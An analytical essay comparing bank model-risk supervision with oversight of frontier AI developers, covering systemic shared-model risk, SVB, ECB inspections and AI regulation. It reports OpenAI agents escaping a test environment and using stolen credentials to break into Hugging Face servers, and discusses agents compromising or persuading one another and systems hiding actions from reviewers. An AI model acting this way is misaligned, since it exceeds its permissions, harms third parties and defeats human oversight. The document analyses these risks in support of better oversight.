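In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what happens to staff who deal with outside reviewers. The background was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

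According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body.

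ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts of the firings. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

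OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also answered the letter in an internal memo.

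Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. A bank would also dismiss a validator who gave customers' records to a stranger, and an evaluator such as METR has no right to everything a developer knows. If the researchers broke a clear rule, their dismissals aren't evidence that OpenAI punishes criticism. If the rule was vague, or OpenAI enforced it only against people whose findings were unwelcome, the dismissals are strong evidence that its reviewers lack protection.

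The effect on other reviewers depends only partly on who was right. An employee who has to answer METR's questions next month may say less because of what happened to Korbak. OpenAI's refusal to give details may protect confidential information or the researchers' privacy, but it makes this worse because staff can't tell what is allowed. The Code of Practice lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI could publish the results of such surveys from before and after October to show how much damage was done.

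It would also help to know whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the evidence before the dismissals. If independent directors had agreed that the researchers broke a clear rule, OpenAI's account would be much easier to believe. The Parliamentary Commission's proposed protection covered only the heads of a bank's control functions, but a developer could extend it to anyone who works with an outside evaluator. Before the work starts, the developer and the evaluator could also agree in writing on what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. The developer could still fire someone who leaked its secrets, but only after showing the directors the evidence.

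## Adding up risk across models and firms

Even reviewers with enough independence and power can approve fifty bank models one at a time without noticing that all fifty depend on the same mistake. Supervisors therefore want banks to assess their models together as well as separately. But each bank assesses only its own models, and some of the worst losses of 2008 came from a mistake that many firms shared.

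### What a bank adds up

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept SR 11-7's principle that a bank should assess its models in aggregate as well as individually. They say aggregate risk can come from shared assumptions, data or methods, from models that feed into one another, and from anything else that could make several models go wrong at once.

Suppose a bank uses one model to approve mortgages, another to forecast losses on home-equity loans and a third to plan for a recession. Each has a 5% chance of badly underestimating losses. If the errors are independent, all three models will badly underestimate losses about 1 time in 8,000. If all three rely on the same house-price forecast and usually fail because that forecast is wrong, the chance could be close to 5%. A validator who examined each model separately would find a 5% chance in both cases. To tell the cases apart,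 someone has to search the bank's model inventory for shared inputs.

The agencies don't suggest that a bank find out whether its competitors use the same forecast, and the competitors probably wouldn't tell it. The closest they come is in the guidance on vendors, where they want a bank to validate and monitor a model it buys but accept that the vendor may withhold the code, data or method. Fifty banks could each do this well for the same product without learning that the others depended on it.

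### Fifty firms and one shared flaw

Suppose fifty firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. In one case, the failures are independent. In the other, a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a flaw in an AI model they all use, so all fifty fail together about once every 1,000 years.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's yearly chance of failure | 1% | 1% |
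| Average number of failures a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 14 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance that at least one fails | 39.5% | 36.5% |

The shared flaw makes a mass failure about 14 million times more likely than if the firms failed independently, but each firm's own risk figure stays the same. Even if only a hundredth of each firm's risk came from the flaw, a mass failure would still be more than a million times more likely.

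Past failures would probably not reveal the flaw either. Over 20 years, the fifty firms would have about ten failures in total, on average, and there is a 98% chance that the flaw would have caused none of them. A supervisor could find the danger only by asking which AI model each firm used.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. A hospital that knew exactly how often its own computers broke down might still not have expected its suppliers' computers to stop on the same morning.

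### How mortgage securities got their ratings

The mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis contained a shared error of this kind. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors slices of the borrowers' payments. Losses hit the bottom slice first and reached the top slice only after the slices below it were wiped out. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded each slice, and the top ones usually got triple-A, the highest grade.

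The safety of a top slice depends on how many borrowers default and on whether they default together. Suppose a pool has 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.08%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the whole country. Each borrower's chance of default is 37% if prices fall and 7% if they don't. The average is still 10%, so a bank that checked the figure for individual borrowers would find nothing wrong. But a fall in prices almost always causes more than 20 defaults, so the top slice now loses money about 10% of the time, more than 100 times as often as before.

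According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the model Moody's used for these securities put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. Moody's did not adjust its scenarios even as prices reached record levels.

Banks also bundled the riskier slices of many mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced those too. The agencies again made a similar assumption, that slices from different pools would seldom fail together, so they rated about 80% of a typical CDO triple-A. A former Moody's managing director told the Commission that the company had no good model for estimating these correlations, so its staff "made them up".

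Nate Silver compared the predictions with the results in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). S&P's rating implied that a triple-A CDO had a 0.12% chance of default within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. The Commission found that of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. (A downgrade is much less serious than a default, but a triple-A rating is supposed to make even that rare.)

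### Why validation at each bank missed the error

A validator who compared the predictions with past defaults would have found little wrong, because the available data came mostly from years of rising prices. All the banks had much the same data, so their validators' checks would not have been independent of one another.

Many banks also treated the rating as a substitute for their own review. Citigroup held about $43 billion of the safest CDO slices. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Commission that a warning that $40 billion of them had a one-in-a-billion chance of going bad would not have been useful, because everything carried that level of risk. In November 2007 Citigroup estimated its losses on subprime mortgages at $8 billion to $11 billion, and Prince resigned.

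A good validator could have protected a single bank. Goldman Sachs decided in December 2006 to reduce its exposure to mortgages, and did so partly by selling securities to other investors. That was effective risk management for Goldman, but the securities were just as dangerous to their new owners. Such losses could then spread, as when AIG's collapse threatened the banks it had insured. The total risk falls only if a firm that finds a flaw warns others or stops making the product.

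### Haldane on stress tests

In the February 2009 speech "Why banks failed the stress test", Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, blamed disaster myopia, network externalities and misaligned incentives.

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the risk of disasters that haven't happened lately. Banks had fitted their models to data from an unusually calm decade, so fairly ordinary turmoil looked impossible. In August 2007, Goldman's finance chief reported price moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Haldane pointed out that, under a normal distribution, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should happen only about once in the age of the universe. It is far more likely that the models were wrong.

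A network externality arises when one bank's actions change the risks that other banks face. If a bank sells assets to save itself, it lowers the value of everyone else's assets. A bank's safety also depends on the banks it lends to and on the banks those banks lend to, whose accounts it can't see. Banks' own stress tests mostly ignored these effects.

Haldane illustrated misaligned incentives with a meeting before the crisis at which officials asked bankers why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that staff had no reason to show managers a severe test, because in a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Both predictions were largely right.

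AI developers are at least as likely as banks to underestimate the risk of disaster, since nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. They have less reason to expect a government rescue, because no government can reverse an epidemic, but their staff may still avoid studying a scenario in which they would lose their jobs whatever they did.

Haldane wanted the authorities to give every bank the same scenarios, work out how the banks' responses would affect one another, and have them run the tests again. This could work for frontier developers. For example, a government could ask each developer how it would keep monitoring its agents during a large cyberattack. Each might have a sensible plan to switch to a backup cloud provider, but they might all have chosen the same provider, and no one would discover this without comparing the answers.

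### When a shared risk model causes the crisis

Firms can also be in danger because they use similar risk models, even if each model is reasonable. Jon Danielsson and colleagues warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that rules based on value at risk could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. Traders respond to the models, and what traders do affects prices. The usual models leave this out and treat market risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect.

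Suppose fifty banks each hold $10 billion of shares and have a VaR limit of $250 million. When the daily standard deviation of share prices is 1%, each bank's 1% VaR is about $233 million. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5%, VaR rises to about $349 million, and each bank has to sell about $2.8 billion of shares to get back under its limit. One bank might be able to do this without much effect on prices, but fifty banks would have to sell about $140 billion at the same time, which would push prices down, raise volatility and put them over their limits again.

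Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which put them in step with one another and made the bridge sway more. An engineer testing the bridge with one walker would have missed this problem.

A shared risk model doesn't make a crash inevitable, because investors who use different models, or who can wait, may buy when the banks sell. A crash would also be less likely if limits tightened at different times for different firms.

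An AI model's risk from attackers can also grow with its popularity. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a model becomes a more attractive target as more firms build on it, because a successful attack gains more but may be no harder to develop. A security test done when ten firms used a model may therefore understate the danger once a thousand do. They also find that firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, because each ignores the harm it would pass on.

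### Many agents on one AI model

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much of this risk remains when a firm spreads its work over many agents. They measure it by expected shortfall, which here is the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases.

In the example, the shared AI model fails in 3% of cases, and when it fails it does 1 unit of harm per agent. Each agent also does an average of 0.15 units of harm for reasons unrelated to the other agents. The overall average is 0.03 × 1 + 0.15, or 0.18 units per agent.

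As the number of agents grows, their separate mishaps average out. Without shared failures, the expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, would approach 0.15 per agent. Shared failures don't average out, and because they occur in 3% of cases, they make up three-fifths of the worst 5%. They add 0.6, bringing the expected shortfall to 0.75. In general, if a shared failure has probability *p* of 5% or less and does *M* of harm per agent, expected shortfall approaches *M* × *p* ÷ 0.05 plus the average harm per agent from separate mishaps. This doesn't depend on the number of agents, so 2 million agents would be no safer than 2,000.

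A firm that set its limits as if the agents were independent would therefore plan for about 0.18 in its bad cases but could get 0.75. Nagaraj and Lee would have the firm count the shared part in full and average only the rest. A firm can reduce the shared part by giving a new version of the AI model to a few agents first, so that a bad update can't reach all of them at once.

An agent can also pass a compromise to other agents through shared passwords or tools. How far it spreads depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. As with a disease, a large outbreak is possible only if this ratio is above 1. If each agent is linked to ten others and the compromise crosses 8% of links, the ratio is 0.8, and an outbreak dies out after about five agents on average. If it crosses 12% of links, the ratio is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold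 reaches about 31% of all the agents, however many there are. At a ratio of 2, it reaches about 80%.

A firm can limit an outbreak by dividing its agents into groups that share nothing. If each affected agent initially spreads the problem to two others on average, and the firm has 16 such groups, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most about 5% of all agents. The limit doesn't apply if an attacker gets into all 16 groups.

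Agents can also persuade one another. A compromised agent might tell another that the finance director has approved a payment, and the other agent would then make the payment with its own legitimate permissions. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, shared tools and passwords contribute 0.8 to the branching ratio and persuasion contributes 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A firm could therefore pass an audit of its network and still suffer a large outbreak. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread the attack by both routes. If it can only persuade others, neither route's contribution exceeds 1 and the firm in the example is safe from a large outbreak.

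### Why different AI models may not be enough

The usual remedy for a shared flaw is to use AI models from several developers. This helps because an attack designed for one model often fails against another. But Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can still go wrong together if they imitate one another more in a crisis.

In a hypothetical example, every agent runs on a different AI model and has nothing in common with the others. Each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 on its own, plus a fraction of the average harm its peers are doing. In normal times this fraction is 10%, so average harm is 0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.167. In the 3% of cases that are stressful, the fraction is 60% and average harm is 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or 0.375. Expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, is then about 0.29, against an overall average of 0.17. Adding more agents wouldn't reduce it, because they would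 all imitate one another more strongly at the same time.

Splitting the agents into groups that face independent conditions reduces this effect slowly. With 16 groups, about a fifth of the excess over the average remains. A market-wide panic would reach every group, so their conditions would not be independent.

Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that AI agents imitate one another more under stress a conjecture, and nobody has tested it. They describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents herded less than finance professionals. The agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* also describes simulations in which agents built on large language models behaved less alike but more unpredictably.

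The same experiment also showed how agents could fail together without imitating anyone. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of all the agents' decisions became outright errors, although the written probabilities had not changed. Different developers train their models on much of the same human writing, so their models could easily share a habit like this.

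All these numbers are illustrative, like those in Nagaraj and Lee's work on single agents. The most important ones may be the hardest to estimate, because a firm may have had at most one shared failure.

### Two dangers called systemic

People use "systemic risk" for two different dangers from AI. One is shared-model failure, in which many organisations rely on the same AI model, so its failure affects them all at once. The other is direct harm, in which one developer's AI model injures people who may never have used it, for example by helping someone start an epidemic. Financial regulators usually mean shared-model failure, while the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers is mainly about direct harm.

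The banking analogy fits shared-model failure fairly well. Like a shared model, triple-A mortgage securities were a product that many firms trusted without checking for themselves, and the remedies are similar. Someone outside the firms has to find out what they have in common and limit their dependence on it. Model risk management inside each firm can supply the information for this, but it can't add up the risk across firms.

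The usual advice to diversify may be wrong for direct harm. A financial system can survive a few failures, so the important figure in the fifty-firm table is the chance of ten or more. For engineered epidemics, the chance of even one matters. If fifty AI models each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one would be 39.5% per year. If everyone used the same model, and it had a 1% chance per year, the overall chance would also be 1%.

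Governments may therefore want more AI models for some uses and fewer for others. Hospitals and payment systems would be safer with several AI models to fall back on, while the public would be safer if very few AI models could help design a pathogen. The world wouldn't necessarily be safer with one developer, though, because a monopolist might take less care, and its single AI model might be riskier than any of the fifty.

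Looking for shared assumptions, as banks do, is still useful to a developer worried about direct harm. Suppose an AI model writes code for the developer's own systems and a copy of the model reviews it. The writer and the reviewer are unlikely to fail independently, like the chatbot filters that one disguised request could get past. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that adding more monitors doesn't remove a blind spot they all share.

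AI can also harm financial firms directly, whatever AI they use themselves. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Even a perfect inventory of the AI models those banks used would not have shown that an attacker was using these tools against them.

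### What financial regulators did in autumn 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board looks for threats to the EU's whole financial system. Its earlier report, ESRB (2025), warned that a small number of AI providers could become single points of failure and that similar AI models could leave many firms with the same exposures. It ranked both risks below the difficulty of monitoring AI systems at all.

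In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, sent on 31 August 2026, Bailey (2026) wrote on behalf of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 crisis. The letter called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Bailey wanted financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption to several firms or to the technology they share, which goes further than asking each firm to plan for disruption of its own.

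By October, three of the main US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, people familiar with the matter told Anand and colleagues. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A good plan can help a bank resume work sooner after a shared failure, but it may depend on a supplier that has also failed.

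The FSB followed in early November with 12 "sound practices" that financial institutions should consider when adopting AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a 9 November meeting with euro-area finance ministers, described AI as both a key driver of banks' competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability.

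On 18 November, the ECB published a more detailed study, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which examined how banks, asset managers and the companies they finance use AI. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the main findings. Firms that use the same technology could face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, so a fault in one AI model could affect both a bank that uses it to detect fraud and a fund that uses it to choose shares. A financial firm could also be exposed through the companies it lends to or invests in. The study called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

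Some of that oversight exists. Britain's regime for critical third parties gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial institutions, as Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* explains. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, which the authorities can combine to see which firms depend on which suppliers. The combined registers are the closest thing to an inventory that covers more than one firm. The EU authorities used them to choose the first 19 critical providers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

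A supervisor could use such registers to estimate the shared part of the risk in the fifty-firm example if the registers recorded which AI model each product uses. A bank may buy fraud-detection software from a small vendor without knowing that the software uses the same AI model as the bank's own customer-service agent. Because the regimes exist to keep financial services running, they also give overseers little reason to ask whether that AI model could help someone make a weapon.

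## Absorbing losses and enforcing limits from outside

A bank's own procedures are only part of what protects its depositors. Capital, deposit insurance and supervisors can still limit the harm if validators, risk staff and auditors all miss a faulty credit score. Frontier AI developers have much less in place to limit the harm if their internal procedures fail.

### What stands behind a bank's own checks

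Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, of which $92 billion came from depositors and $8 billion from shareholders. The $8 billion is its capital. If the bank's models underestimate defaults and it loses $5 billion, the shareholders lose most of their money and the depositors lose nothing. The capital protects depositors whichever model was wrong, even if nobody finds the error.

If a bank's losses exceed its capital, the FDIC covers each depositor up to $250,000. The FDIC usually takes over a failed bank on a Friday and tries to sell it to another bank by Monday. The largest banks must also plan how the authorities could wind them down without causing other banks to fail.

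Long before that, examiners can read a bank's files, question its staff and tell it to fix what they find. If the bank doesn't, supervisors can fine it, remove executives or restrict its business. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing in 2018 and kept the limit in place for seven years.

Bank-style model risk management depends on the bank's ability to absorb losses and on limits enforced from outside. In SR 26-2, which is nonbinding, the Federal Reserve and other agencies accept that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation. They advise people who use a model to understand its limits and consult other information too. That advice is reasonable for a bank that can lose several billion dollars and still repay its depositors, but it is much less reassuring for a company whose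 AI model might help someone start an epidemic.

### Why AI agents have no counterpart to capital

Capital works because a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss from any source. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. One reason is that they see no defensible way to measure lost money, exposed data and broken rules in a common unit, which was also a problem in their ranking of agents.

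Instead of capital, a firm has containment, such as human review, permission limits and ways to undo an action. These safeguards are not interchangeable, since hiring more reviewers doesn't make a payment easier to reverse. Each addition also helps less as the firm adds more. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, each unit of review initially cut the 99th-percentile loss per session by about $4,056. Near maximum review, another unit cut it by only $589.

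Irreversible harm is the more serious problem. Shareholders can cover a $1 billion loss by putting in another $1 billion, but no reserve can make stolen medical records secret again.

The lack of a common unit seems less of an obstacle than Nagaraj and Lee suggest, because governments routinely put money values on harm. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule justifies its cost. But these values help only with choosing safeguards in advance. No company could hold enough money to cover a catastrophe. At $13 million each, 10 million deaths come to $130 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

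Even if a large capital reserve could never repair the damage from a catastrophe, it could still make an AI developer more careful, because its owners would have more to lose.

### When only prevention is enough

Nagaraj and Lee prove the point about irreversible harm formally. In their example, a firm wants the average financial harm in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions to stay below $2,500. It can pay for review, for ways to reverse or shrink harm, and for prevention, which makes a type of action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to make irrevocable payments. The key assumption, as in their result about monitoring, is that review and reversal have no effect on irreversible actions.

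Suppose irreversible payments occur in a share *p* of sessions, where *p* is at most 1%, and each costs at least *θ*. Even if the firm eliminated every other kind of harm, the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions would be at least *θ* × *p* ÷ 0.01. With *θ* at $50,000 and *p* at about 0.59%, this lower bound is about $29,700, nearly twelve times the limit. The simulated average was about $148,000 because many payments were well above $50,000.

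No amount of spending on review or reversal can lower this figure. The cheapest acceptable design prevented about 99% of the irreversible payments, even though prevention was the most expensive safeguard per unit.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the proof depends on this assumption. They describe it as a claim about how a particular system is built, which a firm has to defend case by case. If review stops a share *q* of irreversible actions before they take effect, the harm falls by the same share. In the example, $148,000 × (1 − *q*) must be no more than $2,500, so review would have to stop at least 98.3% of irreversible actions.

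A firm might achieve that by having someone approve every large payment before it goes out. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers could block irreversible payments, but they stopped 90% of the harmful actions they reviewed and could not review everything when many alarms came at once. At best, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in an irreversible payment, or about 660 a year for an agent with a million sessions a year.

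For frontier AI, the assumption is most realistic when the developer no longer controls the last step before the harm. Nobody at the company reviews what a thief does with stolen weights or what strangers do with published ones, so the company can rely only on prevention. The assumption is false for a chatbot whose answers pass through a filter before reaching the user, though the filter may miss too many dangerous ones. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify, because review might work until the system learned to hide its actions from the reviewers.

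Preventing harm often requires a company to give up something it could sell, before anyone has been hurt. That is a good reason for an outsider to have the power to insist on it. Banks have such outsiders, with mixed results.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Between 2019 and 2021 its assets tripled, from $71 billion to $211 billion, as customers deposited the money they had raised. Most of these deposits exceeded the insured limit. The bank invested mainly in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise.

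One of the bank's models estimated how much a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's assets minus the value of its debts. That estimate depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money. Low-interest deposits that stay for years become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its securities.

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets and $180 billion of deposits, and a one-point rise in rates cuts the value of the assets by 4%, or $8 billion. If the deposits behave like two-year debt, their value falls by about 2%, or $3.6 billion, and the bank is $4.4 billion worse off. If its staff assume three years instead, the calculated fall in the deposits' value is $5.4 billion, and the bank appears only $2.6 billion worse off.

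SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022, after exceeding its own limit on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review, calls the new assumption poorly supported. The measured risk fell, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". The bank was also removing hedges against rising interest rates. Customers then moved their money into accounts that paid interest or took it elsewhere, and the bank was soon over its limit again.

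The internal checks had common weaknesses. Staff did not compare the model's forecasts with outcomes. The risk group worked with the business instead of challenging it. Internal auditors had been flagging incorrect data since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get it fixed. The interest-rate measure in the board's risk appetite covered only a fall in rates. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them.

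Supervisors could see much of this at the time.

| Date | At the bank | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Exceeds its interest-rate limit | See the breaches, issue no formal finding on them |
| November 2021 | | Issue six findings on access to cash |
| January 2022 | Discusses the longer deposit assumption | Record no concern |
| April 2022 | Adopts the assumption | Record no concern about a list of weaknesses the bank presents |
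| May 2022 | | Issue three findings on governance |
| August 2022 | | Downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Earns less interest although its model predicted more | Issue a finding that the simulations are unreliable |
| March 2023 | Fails | Have not yet delivered an enforcement memorandum |

Before 2021, a single examiner had two to three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and investments at SVB, and sometimes liquidity and model risk as well. In 2021 a larger team took over, but it postponed its full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023. Supervisors spent more than seven months on the memorandum, according to the Federal Reserve. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

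On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of all deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve was fairly critical when it reviewed its own conduct. It blamed a culture of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus, and described a policy shift that raised the burden of proof on supervisors. According to blunter testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), supervisors had failed to enforce standards they knew SVB was not meeting. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. On any of these accounts,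 the supervisors had enough access and authority to act sooner.

SVB's shareholders lost nearly everything, and its holding company went bankrupt. The government protected all depositors, including those above the insured limit, at both SVB and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion. The FDIC is recovering it from banking groups that had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits, initially 114 groups. These groups had no say in SVB's assumption about its deposits, but their money could cover the resulting loss. A levy on other AI developers could not undo the harm to the victims of an epidemic.

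AI has since revived the argument over how easily supervisors should be able to criticise a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that raise the threshold for such criticism.

### What outside inspectors found at 65 banks

Disasters make supervision look worse than it is, because few people hear about the faults that supervisors find in time. The European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM) gives some idea of how many such faults there are.

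Large European banks may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. They must hold capital equal to a percentage of that total, so a model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold less capital. ECB inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 (ECB, 2021).

The investigations produced more than 5,000 findings, about 25 each. According to the ECB, roughly a third had a material effect on required capital, governance or risk control. Almost every investigation of credit models found serious weaknesses in estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults. Risk-weighted assets for the models under investigation rose by 12%, or about €275 billion (ECB, 2021). At the basic international minimum of 8%, that increase corresponds to €22 billion of capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell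 by about 0.7 percentage points on average.

Banks must validate such models internally and get supervisors' permission to use them to calculate capital requirements, so the findings are good evidence that further outside review is worthwhile. They are weaker evidence of how wrong the models were. The ECB attributes the increase to risks that banks had underestimated, but some findings were rule breaches, and a supervisor who demands more caution will raise the total even if the original estimate was accurate. Comparing the old and new estimates with later defaults would be a better test.

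The review took five years, and the ECB looked only at the topics it thought contributed most to unjustified differences between models. That pace would be far too slow for AI models, which developers often replace within months. But there are only a few frontier developers, each with a few important sets of weights, so the same number of inspectors could visit far more often. The ECB could also let banks keep their models but require them to make corrections by a deadline. A similar power would give an AI supervisor an option between banning a model and doing nothing.

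### Who can inspect a frontier developer

No authority has the same powers over frontier developers that supervisors have over banks. The table lists the main checks on developers as of December 2026, with bank supervision for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they may see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Federal and state examiners | The bank's files, models and staff | They can restrict or halt an activity |
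| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents and, if needed, the AI model and source code | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | No inspector; state offices receive reports | Published policies, incident reports, confidential risk summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Mainly what developers publish or report | No |
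| Voluntary testing | Government institutes in Britain and the United States | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | No |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their AI models itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

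Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow its safety framework, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.0002% of the value of a $500 billion company. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This may be its most useful part, since the state has no inspectors to find those dangers.

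New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing an AI model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped that rule in a deal with the governor. The act creates a new office in the department that supervises New York's banks, but the office won't have a bank examiner's powers. Both state laws also face federal opposition, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

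Government testers may know more about dangerous capabilities than any of these regulators. The UK AI Security Institute tests some AI models before release, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give its US counterpart similar access. But a developer can refuse access, offer it too late to matter, or release the model regardless of what the testers find. Unlike SVB's supervisors, who failed to use their authority, these testers have no authority to intervene. Giving their results to the AI Office before a release would help, because the Commission could then act on them.

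### Independent auditors

Private auditors could fill part of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including AI models it uses only internally, which an audit of released products would miss.

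Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential material and depend less on the company's word. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels was technically or organisationally feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

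The proposal deals well with the speed of AI development because each conclusion would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. For example, if an auditor approved an agent assuming it had no internet access, the approval would end when someone connected it.

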